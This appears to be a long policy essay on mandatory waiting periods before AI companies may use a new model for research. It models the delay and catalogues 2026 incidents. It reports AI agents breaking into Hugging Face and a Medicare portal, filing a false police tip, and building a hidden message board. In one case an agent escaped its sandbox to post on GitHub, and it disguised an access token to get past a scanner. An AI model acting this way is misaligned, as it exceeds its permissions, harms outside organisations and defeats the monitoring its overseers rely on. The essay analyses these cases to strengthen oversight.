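Tadepalli's share is probably the better guide for a short wait, if he is right about the chips. If a law takes away a company's newest model for 60 days, the company still has the chips it bought because of earlier models, so it loses only the model's labour. Over a lag of several years, it might also buy fewer chips, and METR's larger share would then be closer to the true effect.

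To see how much the dispute matters, suppose AI's contribution built up over the year through three successive models of equal benefit. The number three is invented, but it lets us compare the estimates.

| Overall pace of progress | AI's share of the increase | *g* for each model | Delay from a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (METR's main estimate) | 80% | 1.22 | 11 days |
| 2 times | 44% (Tadepalli's formula) | 1.13 | 7 days |
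| 1.4 times (including other companies' models) | 80% | 1.10 | 5 days |
| 1.1 times (METR's low figure) | 80% | 1.03 | 2 days |
| 2.9 times (METR's high figure) | 80% | 1.36 | 16 days |

Tadepalli's correction reduces the delay from 11 days to 7. The uncertainty about the acceleration matters more, since the delay could be anywhere between 2 and 16 days depending on how large the acceleration is.

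All of these figures are much smaller than the published estimates. At 11 days per model, four more generations would add about six weeks, far less than 126 days. Most of the delay in the simulations must therefore come from acceleration that hasn't happened yet. If AI's contribution to research stops growing, the published estimates are much too high.

### A direct comparison of two models

In principle, researchers could measure *g* by giving similar people the same work and different AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this method. The researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Those with Fable 5 matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours,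 or 1.8 times as fast.

Using 1.8 directly as *g* probably overstates the delay, at 27 days for a 60-day wait. The pilot measured people's working time, which is closer to a measure of labour than of research as a whole. With Tadepalli's exponent, the speed-up in research falls to about 1.4 times and the delay to 17 days. If Anthropic developed other models between these two, each step was smaller still. The task also suited AI unusually well, because anyone can time a program and see at once whether a change has helped.

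Work that nobody can score so quickly may benefit much less. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that people can hand many tasks to AI without speeding up overall progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release products only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify.

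Narayanan was responding to Anthropic's published estimates of how much of its research AI leads, which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. Even if AI finished that 26% instantly, research would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast if the rest took as long as before. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps with work that people lead. Still, the calculation shows how a large rise in AI's share of the work can produce a modest rise in speed.

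If Narayanan is right and *g* is close to 1, a gate adds almost no time. At *g* = 1.05, a 60-day wait adds three days, but the company also loses only three days. Lifland and colleagues see this as an advantage of limiting which models may do AI research. The rule has its largest effect if takeoff is fast, and people who doubt that AI will accelerate research should expect it to delay companies very little.

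### Time for people to understand the work

The simulations also depend on how well AI will do the parts of research that are hardest to judge. The model by ronbodkin separates two kinds of research taste, or judgement about what is worth pursuing. The first is predicting whether an improvement in a small experiment will survive at full scale. A company soon finds out whether the prediction was right, so AI can practise this. The second is telling whether a better test score reflects anything of real value. The answer may emerge only after people have used the system for some time, so AI may improve at this much more slowly.

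The AI Futures Project assumes that AI's taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. The ronbodkin model keeps that rate for the first kind of judgement but uses half a standard deviation for the second. It also divides researchers' time between running experiments, judging them and overseeing AI agents. With these changes, it forecasts that AI will dominate top human experts in February 2029. Using the project's faster rate for both kinds of judgement moves the date to June 2027.

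This single assumption moves the forecast by 20 months, almost five times the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait. Readers therefore can't rely on the 126-day figure to be accurate even to within a month.

The ronbodkin model also differs in treating pacing as added work for researchers rather than a fixed wait, because it assumes that people must understand the research and answer for it. The time this work takes depends on how much there is to understand, and faster AI models don't reduce it unless they also make their work easier to follow.

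Suppose a generation takes 120 days, 100 of them on work that AI can accelerate and 20 on people studying the results. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the generation takes 10 + 20 = 30 days, so the company is only four times as fast overall. Even with infinitely fast AI, a generation would take 20 days.

A requirement for human understanding could therefore slow a company most when AI is fastest, whereas a fixed wait adds at most *w* days per model. The two can overlap, since people could do their 20 days of study during a 60-day wait. But the requirement adds time only if someone makes sure that reviewers do the study instead of signing without reading.

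### Data that would narrow the range

The most useful measurement would be *g* for successive models, over weeks of real research instead of eight hours on one task. A company could use random assignment, as METR did, to give some teams the new model and keep others on its predecessor, then compare how much each group's discoveries improved the next training run. The comparison should include work that is hard to score, where Narayanan and ronbodkin expect AI to help least.

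Records of research compute before and after October 2025 would test Tadepalli's explanation. If research compute grew no faster after that date, AI deserves more credit than he gives it. The regular, audited disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose would supply these figures in future. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company divides its computing power, AI's share of research, and how well people oversee AI agents. The company plans to let outside evaluators verify the figures. These measures would help, but none directly shows how much a new model speeds up research.

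The dates when each model finishes training and starts doing research would also help, because they would show whether Anthropic develops models faster than a gate would clear them. Anthropic presumably has these dates, along with the evidence it redacted from METR's report. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the full report.

Anthropic's 14-day wait could also provide some evidence if the company compared the pace of research just before a new model becomes available with the pace just after. Two weeks is a short period for such a noisy measure, and researchers might save difficult jobs for the new model, which would make the old one look worse than it is. The comparison would be more reliable if the company chose the length of each model's wait at random, for example between 14 and 60 days.

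## What comes to light while a model waits

The news argument for a gate depends on serious faults often showing within weeks. In 2026, AI companies published enough dated accounts of misbehaving models to check this roughly. Someone inside the company usually noticed the problem within two or three months, but outsiders tended to hear later.

### Five incidents and their dates

The OpenAI incident is the most fully documented, because OpenAI published a technical report on it on 26 August. By 13 May, agents in training were leaving notes for one another in an internal software store, and the notes grew into a message board that nobody had planned. Around 26 May, one internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test run didn't need to stop.

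OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, after heavy use crashed it, and resumed testing two days later. The managers in charge of incident response still didn't know about the board. Agents built a new one on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Much of this took only 13 hours, according to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

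In June, another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. It retrieved non-public files, though OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. According to a timeline based on government emails in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't email the Australian agency until 10 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement on 24 September.

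Anthropic has also been slow to discover some incidents. In July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026). On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed its findings on such incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and judged their real-world impact minimal.

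An older incident went unnoticed at Anthropic the longest, from January until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a test.

| Incident | Began | Someone at the company noticed | Public disclosure | Days to notice | Days to disclosure |
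|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access by early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September | 182–242 | 221–251 |
| OpenAI agents' message board | 13 May | About 26 May | August | 13 | 80–105 |
| Medicare portal breach | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | 54 | 97 |
| Hugging Face breach | 11 July | 19 July | 21 July | 8 | 10 |
| False police tip | July | About two months later | 9 October | About 60 | 70–100 |

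The Hugging Face breach became public fastest, partly because Hugging Face was monitoring its systems. The company announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, three days before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious.

### What a wait of 14, 60 or 90 days would catch

The earlier curve for *q*(*w*), the chance that a fault surfaces within *w* days, assumed that faults surface at a steady rate, after 60 days on average. We can roughly compare that curve with the five incidents.

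| Wait | *q*(*w*) on the curve | Noticed inside the company | Disclosed to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 21% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 60 days | 63% | 3 or 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 90 days | 78% | 4 of 5 | 1 to 3 of 5 |

The curve is a surprisingly good fit for what companies knew, given that the 60-day average was a guess, but it greatly overstates what the public knew. A reviewer who relied on newspapers would have had a *q*(60) nearer 20% than 63%, so the expected benefit from news would be about a third as large. An embedded evaluator, or a legal duty to report faults promptly, could close much of this gap without lengthening the wait.

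Even the middle column makes the company's response look better than it was. One team saw the message board after 13 days, but the people who could have acted on it didn't grasp its importance until after the Hugging Face breach, more than two months after the board began. If the company had stopped the agents on 26 May, it would have done so 46 days before the breach. In this case the information had arrived, but *a*, the chance that somebody acts on it, was missing. A gate might have helped just by making a manager ask every team about unexplained behaviour before signing, provided the teams answered candidly.

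The delays in the table also run from the start of the misbehaviour, whereas a gate's clock would start when training ended. If a model first misbehaves on day 30 of a 60-day wait, only 30 days remain for someone to notice, and the curve gives 39% instead of 63%.

The least realistic part of the calculation is its steady rate of discovery, because discoveries came in bursts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted the company to search its own records. It published three incidents nine days later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a similar search. In both cases the faults were already in the records, and the companies found them when they looked.

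What reviewers learn during a wait therefore depends a good deal on luck with dates. A model that finished training on 20 May would have completed a 60-day wait on 19 July with no public sign of trouble, two days before OpenAI's disclosure. One that finished on 20 June would have completed its wait on 19 August, when reviewers knew about Hugging Face and Anthropic's three incidents but not about Medicare. For both models, a 14-day wait would have ended before any of these incidents became public, while a 90-day wait would have been long enough for reviewers to learn about Hugging Face.

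### Why known incidents are a biased sample

Faults that nobody has found have no discovery date, so they can't appear in the table. If a tenth of serious faults stay hidden for years, the true average delay is much longer than the average for known incidents.

Recent faults with long delays are also missing. An incident that began on 1 October and took 100 days to come out would become public on 9 January 2027. A count of October's incidents made in early December would include only those that surfaced quickly. The problem is worse for more recent incidents, which makes it hard to tell whether companies are getting faster at finding faults.

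A company's findings also depend on where it looks. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) from cybersecurity tests in which the company thought Claude might have reached the internet. That search missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. Staff found them in August while assembling files for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

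That accidental discovery is some of the best evidence that even a reviewer who understands little can be useful. Anthropic found the missing transcripts because it had to put its records in order for an outsider, not because METR's staff are experts.

The public record also depends on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish most of what the public knows, while a company that publishes nothing appears to have no problems. OpenAI released six cases on 16 September, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). A month later it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI rated two of these four critical, but discovered or disclosed them only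 months after they happened.

Some of the bias is in the opposite direction. If engineers see a fault on the first day of testing and fix it, nobody writes it up as an incident. A complete record would include many of these faults, which would raise *q*(14) in particular. But they are probably the milder faults, which developers would have fixed without a gate.

### A model on the shelf causes no incidents

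The main problem with waiting for problems to surface is that a model nobody can use for 60 days produces no incidents, so a clean record at the end is no evidence that the model is safe.

Amodei's proposal mostly avoids this, since it restricts only capability research. All five incidents in the table happened during training, testing or other internal use, so serious faults can come to light before a model has customers. But finding them requires running the model, which can itself do harm. The Hugging Face breach, for example, happened during a safety test.

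Testing works best on faults that somebody has thought of. A company can set a model thousands of impossible tasks and count how often it cheats. It can also switch off safeguards to see what the model would do without them, which would be hard to justify with customers. Rare faults are harder to find. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 similar tests would have had about a 19% chance of seeing at least one incident, and would have needed about 140,000 tests for a 95% chance. These estimates assume that each test carried an equal and independent risk, but all the incidents came from tests built by one partner and mistakenly connected to the internet. A company that didn't make that mistake might have seen no incidents, however many tests it ran.

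Public use exposes a model to far more situations, and to people trying to make it misbehave. It can reveal faults that depend on an odd combination of software, a rare language or a conversation lasting weeks. Some harms also take time to build up, such as users coming to rely on bad advice.

Yet faults that matter inside a laboratory can go unseen in public use. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* quotes the company's finding that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold under ChatGPT's public settings. A fault that appeared once in 1,000 test runs could appear less than once in 100,000 public ones. If researchers used the model without those settings, they could predict little about its behavior from months of public use without incident.

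### Starting the clock at public release

Dwarkesh Patel's amendment, proposed in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), would bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use that model for at least 90 days. Companies could still take time before release to build safeguards. Patel would even let the released version refuse to help with frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it for their own.

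His main argument is that building a successor is the most dangerous use of any model, so a company that doesn't trust a model with the public should trust it even less with that job. He compares a company that withholds a model from the public but uses it to build the next one to someone who thinks a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with a baby. If the company's monitors can't catch a model helping to make a bioweapon, he doesn't expect them to catch a group of agents secretly corrupting the training data for the next model.

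Patel also expects companies to release less as AI research speeds up. Preparing a model for the public requires safeguards, legal work and training in tasks that research doesn't need, all of which slow work on the next model. In a passage that AdamYedidia quotes, Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness, which put Anthropic's own share of all Claude use at about a third, up from under 10% in the first half of the year. A company that is the main user of its own models has less reason to release them. Under Patel's rule, it would have to release a model to use it for research.

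The rule would also lengthen the delay. If a company needed 45 days to prepare a release, its researchers would get the model 135 days after training ended, compared with 90 if the waiting period started when training ended.

The risk is that a dangerous model reaches criminals, who might get around its safeguards through prompting, and a company can't undo what they do with it. Patel's comparison with the dog is weaker here than it looks. A perfectly obedient model would be dangerous if a poisoner used it but fairly safe if a careful researcher did, so a company could consistently refuse to release it while using it internally. His argument is much stronger for models that companies withhold because they might disobey.

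AdamYedidia found Patel's essay very convincing overall but doubted that a trouble-free period of public use would be strong evidence that a model is safe for AI research. One reason for doubt, which Patel concedes, is that if the public version refuses frontier AI research, users never see how the model behaves on the task the gate is about.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a fault that would be dangerous in research, and that 90 days of public use would expose the fault 63% of the time. If no fault appears in those 90 days, the chance that the model has one falls to (0.05 × 0.37) / (0.05 × 0.37 + 0.95), or 1.9%. If public use would expose the fault only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 4.5%, and that reduction alone hardly justifies 90 days of exposure to misuse. Patel's other aims, such as letting the public and governments see what companies have built, don't depend on how likely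 public use is to expose the fault.

A sensible approval gate would combine evidence from customers and testers. Customers would use the model under its public safeguards while the company and outside testers studied it on AI research tasks in a closed environment, with the settings the company's own researchers would use. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, a limited release to vetted customers would be a better start than a public one.

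### State hazard and step hazard

Waiting produces safety research as well as news, and Gan's model defines precisely when that research justifies the time.

The model separates two sources of danger, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard builds up with each month that people operate a model of a given capability, because every month gives it more chances to do something catastrophic. Step hazard comes with each advance to a more capable model, whose properties nobody yet knows. The chance of catastrophe per month is roughly

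*λ* = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × *e*^(−*S*)

where *h* is the state hazard at the current capability, *k* is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, *v* is the speed of the gain, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Moving at half speed halves the step hazard per month but doubles the number of months, so the total step hazard for the climb is unchanged. Total state hazard doubles. Slowing down without learning anything therefore makes matters worse.

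Safety knowledge changes the result because it reduces both hazards for every later model. A short pause is worthwhile if

(monthly gain in safety knowledge) × (all the hazard still to come) > (state hazard this month)

In Gan's main scenario, reaching AI that dominates top human experts takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Adding a two-month halt to Gan's equations lowers the chance of catastrophe if the halt comes before about month 16 and raises it if the halt comes later. A halt at the start lowers the chance from 75% to about 69%, because current models are fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. A halt just before the end raises it to about 92%, because people spend two more months operating an extremely dangerous model and little later hazard remains to reduce.

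A gate would move less computing power into safety research than this halt does. But Gan's late pause is so harmful because the most capable model stays in operation, and a gate that kept that model out of use would avoid much of its state hazard, although thieves could still steal it. This is another form of the shelf problem, because using a model both reveals information about it and exposes people to it. The equations are an argument for Patel's clock early in takeoff, when models can do limited damage, and against it near the end.

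Under the policy that does best in this scenario, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, which is very different from a 60-day wait. It then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even with safety research only 69% as productive as in the main scenario, the lowest productivity at which the policy keeps monthly risk under Gan's ceiling. Customers get no computing power for 30 months, which no company would volunteer for.

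Both the 75% and the 8% rest on judgement. The AI Futures Project estimated the 75% and judged that a strict safety regime would reduce it to 40%. Gan chose the 8.3% so that a year's pause would produce that result. The value of a month of safety research is therefore an assumption in the model, so the model can't be evidence for it. Gan also cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median risks of 5% to 10%. A lower starting risk reduces what is at stake, but a pause still helps only if *S* grows.

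### How fast safety research can go

Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, on what he would do with slower AI development. His list includes much better ways to see inside models, experienced outside auditors, stronger ways to control AI, and detailed investigations of individual incidents. Only the investigations fit comfortably into a wait of two or three months.

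The Hugging Face breach gives an idea of how long an investigation takes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, appeared 36 days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. OpenAI's technical report came out the same day.

If every fault took 36 days to investigate, a reviewer with a 60-day wait would need to hear of it by day 24. On the steady-rate curve, the chance of that is 33%, about half of *q*(60). The chance is 59% for a 90-day wait and zero for a 14-day wait. Extending a wait from 60 to 90 days therefore brings more benefit than the steady-rate curve alone suggests. Letting the reviewer extend the wait only when a fault comes to light would do nearly as well with less delay.

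OpenAI's investigators found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, Axios reports. Even when the cause is known, removing that behavior may require more training, which produces a new version of the model that people have to test again.

AI could shorten some of this work. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents did the job of alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. For such problems, progress during a wait may depend more on computing power than on how many experts a company employs. Amodei's rule would help here because it exempts safety work.

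The study is weaker evidence about the faults that matter most. Methods that work on small models may fail on frontier ones. The agents also started with failures that people had already described and learned to measure, so they could check at once whether an idea had worked. Nobody had a test for secret message boards in May, because nobody knew that agents would build them. *TASTE* showed that AI judges do much less well at choosing between proposals when they have no score to consult. Noticing that something is wrong, the first stage of safety work, may still take as long as it did in 2026, even if automated research makes the last stage very fast.

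### Dates that companies could publish

Better records would settle much of this. For every serious fault, a company could publish the dates when the model finished training, the fault first appeared, someone first noticed it, managers understood it and outsiders learned of it. It could also report whether a test, a monitor, a customer or a search of old records exposed the fault, and which safeguards were running at the time. With 50 or 100 such cases, researchers could estimate *q*(*w*) directly, and separately for models in testing and in public use. They would also need the dates for models with no known serious faults, since leaving these out would make faults look more common and quicker to be discovered than they are.

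Two independent searches of the same records could help estimate how many faults remain hidden. If one team finds *n*₁ faults, another finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Anthropic's first search found three incidents and its broader search found four, including those three, which gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 and suggests that none were left. But both searches relied on AI to read the transcripts, so both could have missed a kind of fault that Claude tends to overlook. A second search by another company's model, or by people reading a random sample, would be a better check.

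Voluntary disclosure has improved. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a new OpenAI framework that covers, from development onward, unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. The law may be further behind. Constantin reports that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work at Hugging Face, because OpenAI used it only internally.

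A reporting deadline would make a large difference even without a longer wait. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by day 54, but Australia first heard about it on day 83. If a law had required companies to tell a regulator within three days of documenting a breach, the regulator would have known by day 57, three days before a 60-day wait ended.

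## Whether a gate holds under pressure to approve quickly

A company waiting for approval at a gate loses time to its rivals, and perhaps sales, so it has good reason to push for a faster decision. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work on new models, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards made slowing down unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Politicians may also want speed. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying a month later that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

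### How a gate weakens

A gate can lose much of its value without anyone repealing it. The wait may get shorter, or reviewers may do less testing and ask fewer questions in the same 60 days. Exceptions may also multiply until much of the important work bypasses the gate.

Small losses of each kind compound. If exceptions let through a share *e* of the risk, the earlier formula for the benefit from news becomes

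(1 − *e*) × *p* × *q*(*w*) × *a* × *L*

A shorter wait lowers *q*, and a less thorough review mainly lowers *a*, because a hurried reviewer is less likely to connect an incident with the model under review. With the invented figures used earlier, a 60-day gate had a benefit of 1.6% of *L*. If the wait is cut to 45 days, *a* falls from 50% to 35%, and exceptions cover 20% of the risk, the benefit falls to 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.53 × 0.35, or about 0.7% of *L*. Together, three changes that each look modest remove more than half of the benefit.

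Anyone can see when a waiting period has been shortened, because the law states its length. Outsiders can count exceptions if the regulator publishes them. But they will rarely know that a review has become less thorough unless reviewers record what they did.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

By the estimate described earlier, the review deadlines that the FDA accepted in 1992 gained patients at least 140,000 life-years. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of how those deadlines affected the agency's decisions in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that approvals had begun to cluster in the weeks before a deadline, and they compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times.

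| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Company stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2% of the other drugs were eventually withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would imply about 10% for those approved near a deadline. The interval is wide, from 2.6% to 36%, because safety withdrawals are rare and a few drugs can change the result a lot.

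Errors in the data therefore mattered, and FDA staff challenged the data in a letter to the journal. Using the agency's own records, they found no statistically significant link between approval just before a deadline and safety problems. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and stood by their main conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and three other political scientists again found, in the *American Journal of Political Science*, that approvals piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation.

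Nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random, and difficult applications may take longer to decide. A drug with an unclear safety record could therefore reach the final weeks because it was risky, and turn out badly for the same reason. The bunching is harder to dismiss, and shows that a deadline can affect when officials approve a drug, even though missing an FDA deadline doesn't result in automatic approval.

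### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman found a better way to separate time pressure from case difficulty. Their 2017 article in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* studied US patent examiners, who have an average of about 19 hours for each application. The Patent Office gives examiners less time per application as they are promoted. An examiner at the highest grade studied gets about half as long as a new recruit would for a similar application.

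Frakes and Wasserman followed individual patent examiners through their promotions. As promotions cut their allotted time, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more patents, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Growing experience could make quick decisions reasonable, but it does not seem to explain these results, because experience builds up gradually while a promotion cuts the allotted time at once, and better judgement should not produce worse patents.

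US law also makes it easier for a busy examiner to grant a patent than to refuse one. An applicant is entitled to a patent unless the examiner can give a legal reason to refuse, and finding that reason takes work, so a shortage of time leads to grants. If applicants instead had to prove their case to the examiner, the same shortage might lead to more refusals or a longer queue.

### From a maximum to a minimum

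Both studies concern deadlines for reviewers, so neither tests a minimum waiting period. They do suggest that a minimum wait would remove one source of bad approvals, because a reviewer gains nothing by signing on day 10 if the company can't start until day 60.

The patent study also shows why calendar days are a poor measure of scrutiny. An application can sit in a queue for months and get only 19 hours of attention. A 60-day wait contains about 43 working days, or 340 working hours. A reviewer with six models to consider in that time could give each about 57 hours, but a reviewer with twelve could give each only about 28.

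The end of a minimum wait also risks becoming a deadline. If companies, investors and ministers expect an answer on day 60, a reviewer who needs until day 75 will look late. The bunching of drug approvals suggests that many decisions would then come in the final days, whether or not the reviewer was ready. A regulator could reduce this pressure by never promising a decision date and by not judging staff on how many files they close when the wait expires.

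### The time outsiders get to test a model

No law yet imposes a minimum wait on AI companies, but the time they give outside testers shows what happens to a waiting period that only custom protects. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the published figures on that time. Its author gathered them with help from Claude and checked some of them.

| Model and release date | Outside testers | Time before release |
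|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Experts recruited by OpenAI | Recruitment began about 7 months before |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Experts recruited by OpenAI | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, with access 4 weeks before |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
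| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, since some give the period of access and others the period of work. Many companies published no duration. A single figure can also mislead, because a long review may leave little time for its most important part. Experts had early versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months, but *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

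In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days for tests that had previously taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation can speed up existing tests, but it helps less with faults that testers discover only after long experience with a model.

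Testing time partly recovered with GPT-5. METR received a first version of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before its release on 7 August. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published that same July, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, or 15% of that time.

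Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also had access to Opus 4.6. It received one version on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, but decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo resisted the pressure to sign something it didn't believe, but this didn't change the release date because nobody's approval was required. An evaluator's independence is much less useful if a developer can release a model without the evaluator's approval.

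These tests all take place before release. During 2026, the more important decisions moved earlier, to whether a company should keep training a model or using it internally.

### Three holds in 2026

Three interruptions that year came close to a working gate, because in each, someone stopped a model and someone later had to approve its continuation.

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Who ended it | Standard for ending it |
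|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal use of a long-running model | The model got around its restrictions | Not published | OpenAI | Replay of earlier failures |
| Foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models | Fear that users could get around safeguards | 18 days | US Commerce Department | Unpublished evaluation of "diversion risks" |
| OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models | An agent reached the internet | Reportedly 11 days | OpenAI | Gap fixed, and further attacks on the system |

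### OpenAI's replay test

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff had told it to report the results of one task only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The task's instructions asked for a public post on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and posted the results on GitHub. On another occasion, a scanner blocked the model for using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran.

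OpenAI paused the model's internal use. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that evaluates whole sequences of actions instead of each action separately. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. On that basis, it restored limited access.

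Critics objected that OpenAI had published no standard for the replay to meet. It also didn't report how many situations it replayed or what share of the bad actions the monitor caught. In a small test of, say, 30 independent situations, the monitor could have caught every serious action and still had a true miss rate of nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. OpenAI also already knew about the situations it replayed, so the designers knew what the safeguards would face.

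The severity ratings also required judgement. One of the missed actions was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. In another, the model tried to enter computing environments belonging to other employees. The company rated both as low severity, which may be reasonable since neither did any damage, but it also wanted its model back.

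OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy, had a similar weakness. If a model reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, development had to halt until the company had specified safeguards "that would meet a Critical standard", which is circular unless the standard is defined elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August the company was rewriting the framework while much of the work on Astra, a model it thought might have reached that level, was still on hold. There were good reasons to revise a policy that hadn't anticipated the summer's incidents, but revising it during a hold also gave OpenAI the chance to make the conditions for resuming development easier to meet.

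The replay covered only ordinary internal use. On 21 July, a day after publishing its account, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, which involved a cybersecurity test that it had deliberately run without the deployment safeguards. Passing a gate for one use of a model had provided little evidence about the danger of another use.

### The June restriction on Anthropic

Only one of the three holds was imposed by a government, and it began on Friday 12 June. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off the models for everyone, according to Kahn (2026). Officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards.

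Two weeks later the department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but did not change the restriction on Fable 5. Fortune (2026) describes intensive talks during those two weeks and quotes a spokesman who mentioned both security and keeping America "the global leader in AI". Those aims can conflict, and an official responsible for both is under pressure even if no company lobbies them.

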